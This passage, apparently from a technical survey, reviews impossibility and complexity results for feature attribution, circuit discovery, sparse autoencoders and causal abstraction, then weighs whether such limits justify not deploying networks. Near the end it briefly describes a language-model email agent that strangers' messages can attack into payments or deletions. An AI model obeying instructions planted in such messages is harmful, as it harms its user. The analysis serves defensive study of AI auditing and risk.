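Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black picture or the examples in the training data. SHAP starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. A feature's score is the change in its value multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line.

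For example, suppose a model computes x₁²x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Whichever feature SHAP switches first has no effect, and the other then raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a score of ½. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the slopes are 2t² for x₁ and t² for x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives scores of ⅔ and ⅓. The methods disagree, but they share two properties:

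- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

A score can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so both can get large scores, even though the second is statistically unrelated to the signal. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the methods that behave this way include SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. A doctor should therefore not take a high score as evidence that a measurement is related to a disease.

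### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether scores reveal how the model would respond to a change in the input. An example with one feature shows how they can fail to. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But at the input, the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −2. Someone who raised the feature slightly because its score was positive would increase the output of f but reduce that of g.

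A score of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect. The function x − x² gets a score of 0 at x = 1, where its slope is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of survival, a conclusion the scores alone don't support.

Their theorem covers every rule for drawing conclusions from such scores. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input. Let the sensitivity be the probability that the rule correctly returns "falling", for whichever falling model is least favourable to it. Let the specificity be the same for "rising". For any complete and linear attribution method,

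sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in the way in question near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal the slope.

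The proof of the theorem starts with any behaviour near the input and any score. Changing the model's slope further away alters the average output over the baseline without affecting the behaviour near the input, so some slope makes the difference between the output and the baseline average equal to the chosen score. Linearity extends this to many features, because the model can ignore all but one of them. Two models, one rising near the input and one falling, can therefore have identical scores. If the rule returns "falling" for those scores with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

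This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the problematic models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied random models, such as ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score at the input 1 is 0.4a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which has a 30% chance. They prove that the rate is at least a quarter for a family of such cases, but the proof requires the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from the printed statement.

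They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect, and whether the scores identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient (the list of slopes at the input) and LIME, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image test was harsh because it evaluated the scores on ten single pixels at a time, whereas people usually use attribution maps to find important regions.

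Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then testing the model directly. The gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change, and for larger changes one can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more, and knows that the output can't change faster than the feature. If such a change occurs, the output differs from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so testing eleven randomly chosen values will detect a difference more than 90% of the time. For ten features changed together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of tests at roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. A bank can run such tests on its own network, but a rejected applicant usually can't.

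### Completeness and local consistency

The output of a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Within one piece, a given change to a feature always has the same effect, so the scores should arguably be constant there too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) call this property weak dependence on the input and prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that it conflicts with completeness.

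Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. The scores do not reflect this because the line from the baseline to each input first crosses the piece where the output is more sensitive to x₂.

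If the scores were constant over a piece, their sum would be constant too. By completeness, the output would also be constant, which is false for any piece with a nonzero slope. Srinivas and Fleuret also prove the conflict for a looser kind of completeness, which allows any formula that recovers the output from the scores and the input. On each piece, a model with D features has D slopes and one constant term, and D scores cannot represent all D + 1 numbers unless the digits of one score encode two of them.

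A user who cares about small changes can drop completeness and look at the gradient, while one who wants to divide up the whole output can drop weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret keep both properties by also giving scores to the constants inside the network. The two-unit network that turned (0.6, 0.5) into "alarm" computes 3a − 2b − 0.5 near that input, so the slopes 3 and −2 and the constant −0.5 reproduce its score exactly, as 1.8 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.3. But a large network has a constant for almost every unit, so the list is far too long to read. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret merge these scores into a single map, which is only approximate.

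### Useful advice that has to jump

A rejected applicant may care more about what to change than about how much each feature contributed to the model's output. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can both provide recourse and be stable. A method provides recourse if its attribution scores point towards a change that would get the person a better decision, whenever such a change is available to them. It is stable if a tiny change in the input never makes the explanation jump.

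One of their examples, a program that checks the contrast of profile photographs, came from van Erven's trouble getting a Dutch railway card. Let x be how much lighter the person is than the background, and the contrast be x². Suppose the applicant can change x by up to 1 and has to raise the contrast by 0.5. Above x = 0.25 only an increase in x works, below −0.25 only a decrease works, and in between either works. Advice that changes continuously from "decrease" to "increase" must be zero somewhere in between. At that point the applicant gets no advice, although either change would work.

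Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability first, since the explanation is meant to help the person. An explanation could also list every direction that works instead of one. A third option is a model whose accepted inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. The nearest accepted input is then always unique and moves smoothly as the original input changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few more complex models do.

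Retraining a model can change its explanations too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance, and checked it by computer. If one of two correlated features matters more in some models and the other matters more in equally good models, no ranking can at once match every model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. One solution is to average over many models and report a tie. Maps for single decisions also vary. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. The maps may be accurate, because the networks may really use different parts of the recording, but a cardiologist can't treat one network's map as a discovery about the heart.

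### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) set a much lower standard for explanations than giving useful advice. Suppose a user knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The model's answer for one input rules out some functions in that class, and an explanation of that answer may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it can rule out at least one pattern of outputs that the answer alone left possible.

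| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees with no limit on depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor: a box of inputs, most of which get the same label | Trees with no limit on depth | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the whole box gets the same label |
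| Counterfactual: an input that gets a different label | Continuous functions and trees with no limit on depth | Trees of limited depth, or all of these functions if no closer input gets a different label |

The proof for gradients adds a tiny wiggle to the function. Suppose a user knows the slope at one input and wants to predict the outputs at 1,000 others. A wiggle narrower than the distance to the nearest of those inputs can give the function any slope at the first input without changing the other outputs, so knowing the slope doesn't rule out any outputs at the other inputs. The same is true of any finite number of gradients and of the other uninformative explanations in the table (for anchors, as long as the boxes don't overlap).

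This definition counts only what the user can exclude with certainty. Someone who considers such wiggles unlikely might still learn from a gradient, a case that Günther and colleagues leave for future research. The definition also makes the positive results weak, because an explanation only has to exclude a single pattern to be informative. SHAP is therefore informative for trees of depth 5,000 as well as for trees of depth 5. The theorems show that a user needs some limit on the model's complexity, but not how simple the model has to be. The paper's earlier title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, overstated this result.

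If a model can be arbitrarily complex, an explanation of one decision can't support certain conclusions about other inputs. A developer can resolve this by giving the user a proven limit on how fast the output changes as the input changes. Alternatively, the explanation can cover a whole region of inputs, as an anchor does if every input in its box gets the same label. Ordinary programs that search for anchors don't guarantee that the label stays the same, but a verifier sometimes can for a neural network.

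### Explanations with a guarantee

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose program rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. The full set of features is always a sufficient reason but not a helpful one, so people usually want the smallest set.

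For a single linear unit with yes-or-no inputs, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision. Suppose a bank approves a loan if 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6.5, and all four inputs are 1. No single input is enough, because even a, which has the largest weight, guarantees only 5 points. Together, a and b guarantee 8, so the loan is approved whatever the values of c and d. Adding inputs in order of weight, largest first, until the decision is guaranteed always gives a smallest set.

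In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so this shortcut fails. Even to check one candidate set, someone has to prove that the output stays the same for every combination of the remaining features. That is a verification problem. Finding the smallest set adds a search over candidates, and 100 features have about 75 million subsets of five. Barceló and colleagues determined how hard these tasks are in the worst case:

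| Task | Decision tree | Single linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest features whose change alters the output | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |

A coNP-complete task is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. Researchers believe that even a machine that could answer any NP question in one step could not solve Σ₂ᵖ-complete tasks quickly. Unless P equals NP, there is no fast method for finding the smallest sufficient reason even for decision trees, which people often consider easy to interpret.

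An explanation should not have to be the smallest possible set of features. One can start with all the features fixed and let them vary one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if the output might change without it. For 100 features, this takes 100 verifications. No further feature can then be removed from the set, though a different set may be smaller.

Finding a small set of features is harder if the set only has to preserve the output with a probability of, say, 95%, because fixing another feature can lower that probability. Suppose a model with two switches answers "yes" unless the first is on and the second is off, and the input has both on. If both switches vary at random, the answer stays "yes" 75% of the time. Fixing the first switch lowers this to 50%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. The one-at-a-time method can therefore stop at a set that is larger than necessary. *Unifying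 Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that for neural networks, even finding a set from which nothing more can be removed is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a set whose size is within any fixed factor of the smallest.

Bassan and colleagues also found a tractable version, which looks for one set of features that works on average over a whole dataset. Fixing another feature never lowers this average. In the example with two switches, if all four combinations are equally common, the average rises from 62.5% with nothing fixed to 75% with the first switch fixed and 100% with both. Releasing features one at a time therefore works again, and it takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly.

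The guarantee covers only the records in the dataset, and it can be trivial. If one column contains a different value for every patient, fixing that value leaves only one record, so the column passes the test whatever the network computes. With coarser data, a hospital could learn which measurements are enough to predict the network's answers for its past patients, but it would still have no fast general method for finding a minimal explanation of the answer one patient received.

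## Whether a network's internal mechanism can be recovered

Attribution scores and sufficient reasons relate a network's output to its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation in between from the network's weights and activations (the numbers its units output for a given input). An engineer who knew that computation could predict how the network would behave on untested inputs. But the search for a mechanism may take too long, or turn up thousands of mechanisms that fit equally well. Researchers also often study a simplified copy of the network, which may not match the original.

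### Circuits and replacement networks

A circuit is a part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. For example, researchers have identified a circuit that GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses to continue "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna".

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units are easier to label. The most common kind, a sparse autoencoder, takes a list of activations h and computes

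f = φ(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where φ is ReLU or a similar function. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ is close to h while only a few entries of f, the features, are above zero. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined an autoencoder for GPT-2 that turns 768 activations into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time in one of the middle layers. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

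A transcoder has the same form, but its output has to match what one block of the network computes from h, rather than h itself. Researchers can then study the transcoder's features instead of the block's tangled neurons.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, even for a single input. Their proof translates a puzzle, deciding whether a crowd contains k people who all know one another, into a network. With 100 people and k = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups to check.

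The network has an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of people who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if both people's neurons are present, and the output neuron needs k(k − 1)/2 active pair neurons. That is the number of pairs among k people, so k person neurons are enough if those people all know one another. A sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons therefore exists exactly when the crowd contains k people who all know one another. For k = 4, the circuit has 12 neurons.

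This network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. It is also hard when the search is limited to small circuits. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons, and doubling the network multiplies that number by about 1,000. Under a standard conjecture, any method that works on all networks has a running time that depends on a power of the network's size, and that power increases as the circuit grows.

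Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out some approximate answers, assuming that P differs from NP. If a fast method always came within five neurons of the smallest circuit, someone could apply it to six copies of a network joined into one. A total error of at most five neurons would leave at least one copy with no error, so the method would have solved the original problem exactly. A similar result rules out fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size. Neither result rules out a fast method whose circuits are always at most twice the smallest size, for example.

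A year later, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) showed how difficult many related tasks are. In this table, to "patch" a neuron means to replace its activation with the one it has for another input.

| Task | For one known input or a known set | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
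| Find the fewest neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find the fewest neurons to patch so that the output becomes that of the other input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
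| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Not known |
| Find neurons that respond strongly to some given inputs and weakly to others | Fast | Not known |

The first four tasks are also hard to approximate in the ways described above. The check in the fifth row is practical for a single input if the given set is small, since 20 suspect neurons have only about a million subsets.

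The sixth task is easy because its requirement is weak. If neurons are removed one by one, in any order, the output starts right and ends wrong, so at some point removing a single neuron turns a right output into a wrong one. Repeated halving finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit that remains just before that removal is sufficient, but most of its neurons may be superfluous.

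### What worst-case hardness says about trained networks

The networks in these proofs encode puzzles, and trained networks may have circuits that are easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. Different search methods often return different circuits, and a circuit that matches the network on test data may not match it on other inputs. These results are only weak evidence that the problem is hard for trained networks, because a poor search method would also fail on an easy problem.

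One popular method removes components one at a time and leaves each one out if the output barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't find the smallest circuit in every network unless P equals NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it often solves the easier sixth task instead, which would explain why its circuits are useful but contain superfluous parts. Many users could accept those extra parts. For example, an engineer who wants to know which part of a network handles negation may not care whether the circuit has 40 neurons or 60.

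For a single input, several of the hard tasks are NP-complete, so one can translate them into Boolean satisfiability problems, many of which existing programs solve quickly. The tasks are harder when the answer must hold for all inputs. It is therefore easier to find a small circuit that matches a network on one test case than one that matches it on every input, which a safety argument usually needs.

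The results also weaken Potts's argument that networks should be easier to understand than living things. Full access to the weights makes each experiment easy to run, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations researchers may have to try.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If a network is small enough, a computer can try every circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

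Researchers first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. This can be ambiguous even for one neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of its two inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if outputs above 0.5 count as "true", but AND if the threshold is 1.5. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

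The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The two candidates were "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested whether some group of neurons behaved like each intermediate step, including when they replaced the group's activations with those from another input. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

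The experiment gave similar results with other networks and other logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a group of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading.

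Some of this ambiguity reflects real redundancy. If two separate parts of a network can each compute XOR, both can correctly be reported as sufficient circuits, but it would be a mistake to present one of them as the way the network computes its answer. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a neuron or a connection. However, the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and the usual tests gave no basis for choosing between them.

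Large networks may be less ambiguous because they perform many tasks at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates together, the number of explanations fell, but with no clear further drop beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the full count on a language model. Even for a single input, counting sufficient circuits is as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

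Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. In another study, labels for the features of networks with random weights scored about as well as labels for the features of trained networks.

### A mapping that supplies the algorithm

Researchers often use a test called causal abstraction to decide whether a network implements an algorithm. In the example with Anna and Ben, the algorithm might use one variable to record whether the first or the second name appears again, and then output the other name. A mapping translates the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for this variable. The researcher replaces the values of those coordinates with their values from a second sentence, translates the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The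 network passes the test if its output changes as the algorithm's would.

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. Every algorithm for a task then passes it for every network that meets five conditions:

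1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition lets a mapping recover the exact input from the activations. The mapping can then compute the algorithm's variables itself and store them in its coordinates. When the researcher changes a variable, the third condition lets the reverse mapping produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The test therefore succeeds even if the network computes its answer in a completely different way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem of this kind and connects it to an old worry in philosophy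 that, under a loose enough definition, any complex object would count as running any program.

Such mappings can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible kind of network as the mapping and tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. The mapping reached nearly 100% success on untrained models with random weights. It also largely succeeded on the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

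One reply is to limit how complex the mappings can be. With linear mappings, success rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, as it should in a meaningful test. But there is evidence that networks store some information that no linear mapping can read, and a test limited to linear mappings would miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

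A better safeguard is to test the mapping on new material. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training sentences, which suggests that it had memorised the names instead of finding a general mechanism. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples.

Another reply is to accept several valid descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, an explanation of a network might only need to predict its behaviour or help someone control it. This is reasonable as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions in every situation that matters. If two explanations of a braking system make the same predictions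 for dry roads but different ones for ice, an engineer has to test the system on ice before relying on either.

### Replacement networks under paraphrase

An auditor who reads the features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder also needs to know that it behaves like the original network. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five families of language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion weights. They paraphrased sentences at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym. A medium paraphrase replaces every content word before a chosen word. In a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the chosen word.

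For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after an attack. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over all layers.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
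| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

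Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, but those figures are for the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder.

The attack is also stronger than a paraphrase. The researchers recorded the activations for all paraphrases of a sentence, found the smallest box containing them, and searched the whole box for the most damaging point. For GPT-2 the box has 768 dimensions and up to 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and hardly any of its points correspond to a real sentence. In their main example, about growing a biological sample, the paraphrase changes "someone" to "somebody", and the search inside the box removes all four biology-related features from the top eight. The paper doesn't show that the new sentence alone has this effect.

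They then used a verifier to bound the gap between the two networks, meaning the largest error in any single output of the replacement network, anywhere in the box. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that the autoencoder's gap is typically below 1, which is about as much as the attacks changed the model's own activations. The gap widens in later layers. Attacks found larger actual errors there too, so the verifier's loss of precision isn't the only cause.

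The researchers retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a method that penalises the size of the gap over the whole box, which cut the proved bound by about 90%. The new autoencoder was also sparser, with about 14 active features instead of 74, but it reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less well. The median bound was still about 50, whereas a typical box extends only about 0.7 from its centre in its widest direction. For much smaller boxes, which extend 0.01 in every direction, retraining made the median bound worse, raising it from 11 to 30.

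Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The researchers calculated the lowest and highest activation each feature can have there. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. This method treats each feature separately, so the true number of stable features may be higher.

Some of the instability in the features probably comes from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful copy should change when the original does. An autoencoder that always showed the same 20 features would get a perfect overlap score and be useless. The overlap is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness unless one also knows the gap.

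### Circuits and proofs with guarantees

Verifiers can also check circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a network and a copy of the circuit the same input and use a verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of a photograph. Researchers usually fix the neurons outside the circuit at zero or at an average value, which is somewhat arbitrary. A second type of proof covers every combination of values these neurons can take for inputs in the region.

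Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to test their method on image classifiers common in verification research. Circuits found by ordinary sampling-based methods stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while the new circuits came with proofs that they would still match it after such changes.

A guarantee of faithfulness doesn't settle which circuit is the right one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The network combines all six with XOR. All but the first cancel out, so the output is always x₂.

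The first component alone is a perfect circuit. The first three together also form one. Removing any single component from it changes the output, because the second and third cancel each other only when both are present. A method that tries to remove one component at a time could stop at this circuit, which is three times larger than necessary. The second and fourth components form another perfect circuit, and nothing can be removed from it without changing the output. An engineer who found only this last circuit would conclude that the network uses x₁, although x₁ never affects the output.

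A stronger guarantee that a circuit is small takes more checks. With 1,000 components, about ten checks are enough to find a circuit with one essential component. Ensuring that no single component is unnecessary can take hundreds of thousands of checks. Each check is a verification problem, which is NP-hard in the worst case.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used knowledge of a model's mechanism to shorten proofs of its accuracy. They trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but with 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes about 17 million runs. Someone who knows how the model picks out the largest number can prove a minimum accuracy with far less computation. They tested their proofs on models trained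 from 151 random seeds and found that a more faithful account of the mechanism led to a tighter bound. The main difficulty was small irregularities in the weights that no simple description captures. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each, and the resulting errors add up.

These results fall far short of covering the strongest language models in use today. Ladner and Althoff could verify replacement networks for models with more than a billion weights, but only one layer at a time. They hope to link the layers by proving that the possible outputs of each layer lie inside the box of inputs assumed for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, the box is about five times too small. Even with a complete chain of such proofs, a replacement network can match the original closely and still have no feature for the dangerous behaviour an auditor is looking for.

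## Whether a proved limit is a reason not to deploy

If nobody can prove a network safe or recover its mechanism, an auditor may advise a hospital not to use it. When that advice rests on a theorem, it needs four premises:

1. The theorem covers the network in question.
2. The failure it guarantees can occur in use, through an attacker or by chance.
3. The surrounding system would not contain the failure.
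4. An available alternative does better and is not under the same limit.

If all four are true, the hospital should not use the network, but if any is false, the theorem alone is no reason to reject it.

Three systems serve as test cases for these premises. According to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston runs all of its 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through a neural network and gives the result to a radiologist. The second system, the ACAS Xu prototype, gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. The third is a language-model agent that reads a user's email and can send messages, make payments and delete files.

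### Whether the theorem covers the network

The geometric theorems about adversarial examples assume that data is spread far more evenly than the photographs researchers have measured. Nobody has shown that mammograms are spread that evenly. If the hospital shows its radiologists SHAP or Integrated Gradients maps, the theorems about feature attribution may well apply. But they limit what a radiologist can conclude from these maps and have no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right.

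The ACAS Xu networks belong to a class for which verification is NP-hard, yet Reluplex proved several of their safety properties within hours. The premise is more plausible for the email agent, because emails from strangers contain many claims the agent can't check.

Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, notes that many popular summaries turned this into the stronger claim that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were true, the response points out, formal verification would hardly be worth funding.

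Attacks fooled all 192 image classifiers that researchers tested at several resolutions, so a hospital has reason to worry about adversarial examples even without a theorem. This measurement is a reason not to use today's networks, but a theorem that applied would support a stronger conclusion, because it would also rule out future networks.

### Whether the failure would happen, and what would stop it

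Anyone who knows the email agent's address can attack it as often as they like. To attack the mammogram reader, someone would have to alter images between the scanner and the network, and would need a motive such as insurance fraud or sabotage. Someone attacking the collision-avoidance networks would probably fake another aircraft's position.

Failures can also happen by chance, although random noise rarely produces the small changes that attackers find. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested the laser-based obstacle detector in Baidu's self-driving software. In *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM), they report that adding ten random points outside the driving area hid an obstacle in 27 of 1,000 tests. The original data normally had more than 100,000 points. In 24 of the 27 failures, one added point was enough on its own, so a speck of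 dust might have the same effect.

Whether such a failure causes an accident depends on the rest of the car. Suppose the detector checks the road ten times a second and has a 2.7% chance of missing the obstacle each time. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 2 in 10¹⁶, and the car would almost certainly brake in time. If the same speck of dust caused all ten misses, the chance would still be close to 2.7%.

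A radiologist who looks at every mammogram can catch many of the errors made by a network that reads them. But if the hospital let the network dismiss images that nobody else saw, nobody would catch the cancers it missed. A bad turn chosen by a collision-avoidance network may be correctable a moment later if the other aircraft is still far away, but not if it is close. If an AI agent makes a mistaken payment or deletes the wrong file, its user may never recover the money or the file.

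### Whether anything else does better

For mammograms, the alternative to a network is a radiologist working alone. Radiologists also make mistakes, and Dai and Gifford's theorem covers their perception as well as a network's. For collision avoidance, the alternative is the original lookup table, which takes up far more memory but lets engineers inspect every entry. Collision avoidance therefore has a good alternative, but it is also where the theorem matters least, because verifiers can handle those networks.

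The alternative to the email agent may be a human assistant, who can also fall for a scam. For a fixed task, such as paying the same bill every month, the alternative may be an ordinary program that never treats the text of an email as an instruction. The argument for abstaining is strongest when an agent has broad powers and reads strangers' messages but does work that such a program could do.

### A break-even point

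Some invented figures show how to compare a network with its alternative. Suppose the network errs in 1 of 10,000 ordinary cases and the alternative in 5. Attacks succeed against the network 90% of the time and never against the alternative. In a million ordinary cases, the network makes 100 errors and the alternative 500. Each attack adds an average of 0.9 errors to the network's total, so about 444 attacks, or 1 for every 2,250 ordinary cases, would erase its 400-error advantage.

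Other assumptions move this point:

| Change to the example | Break-even share of attacked cases |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,250 |
| An error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm | 1 in 22,500 |
| Attacks also fool the alternative 30% of the time | 1 in 1,500 |
| A second network checks the first, and half of the successful attacks fool both | 1 in 900 |

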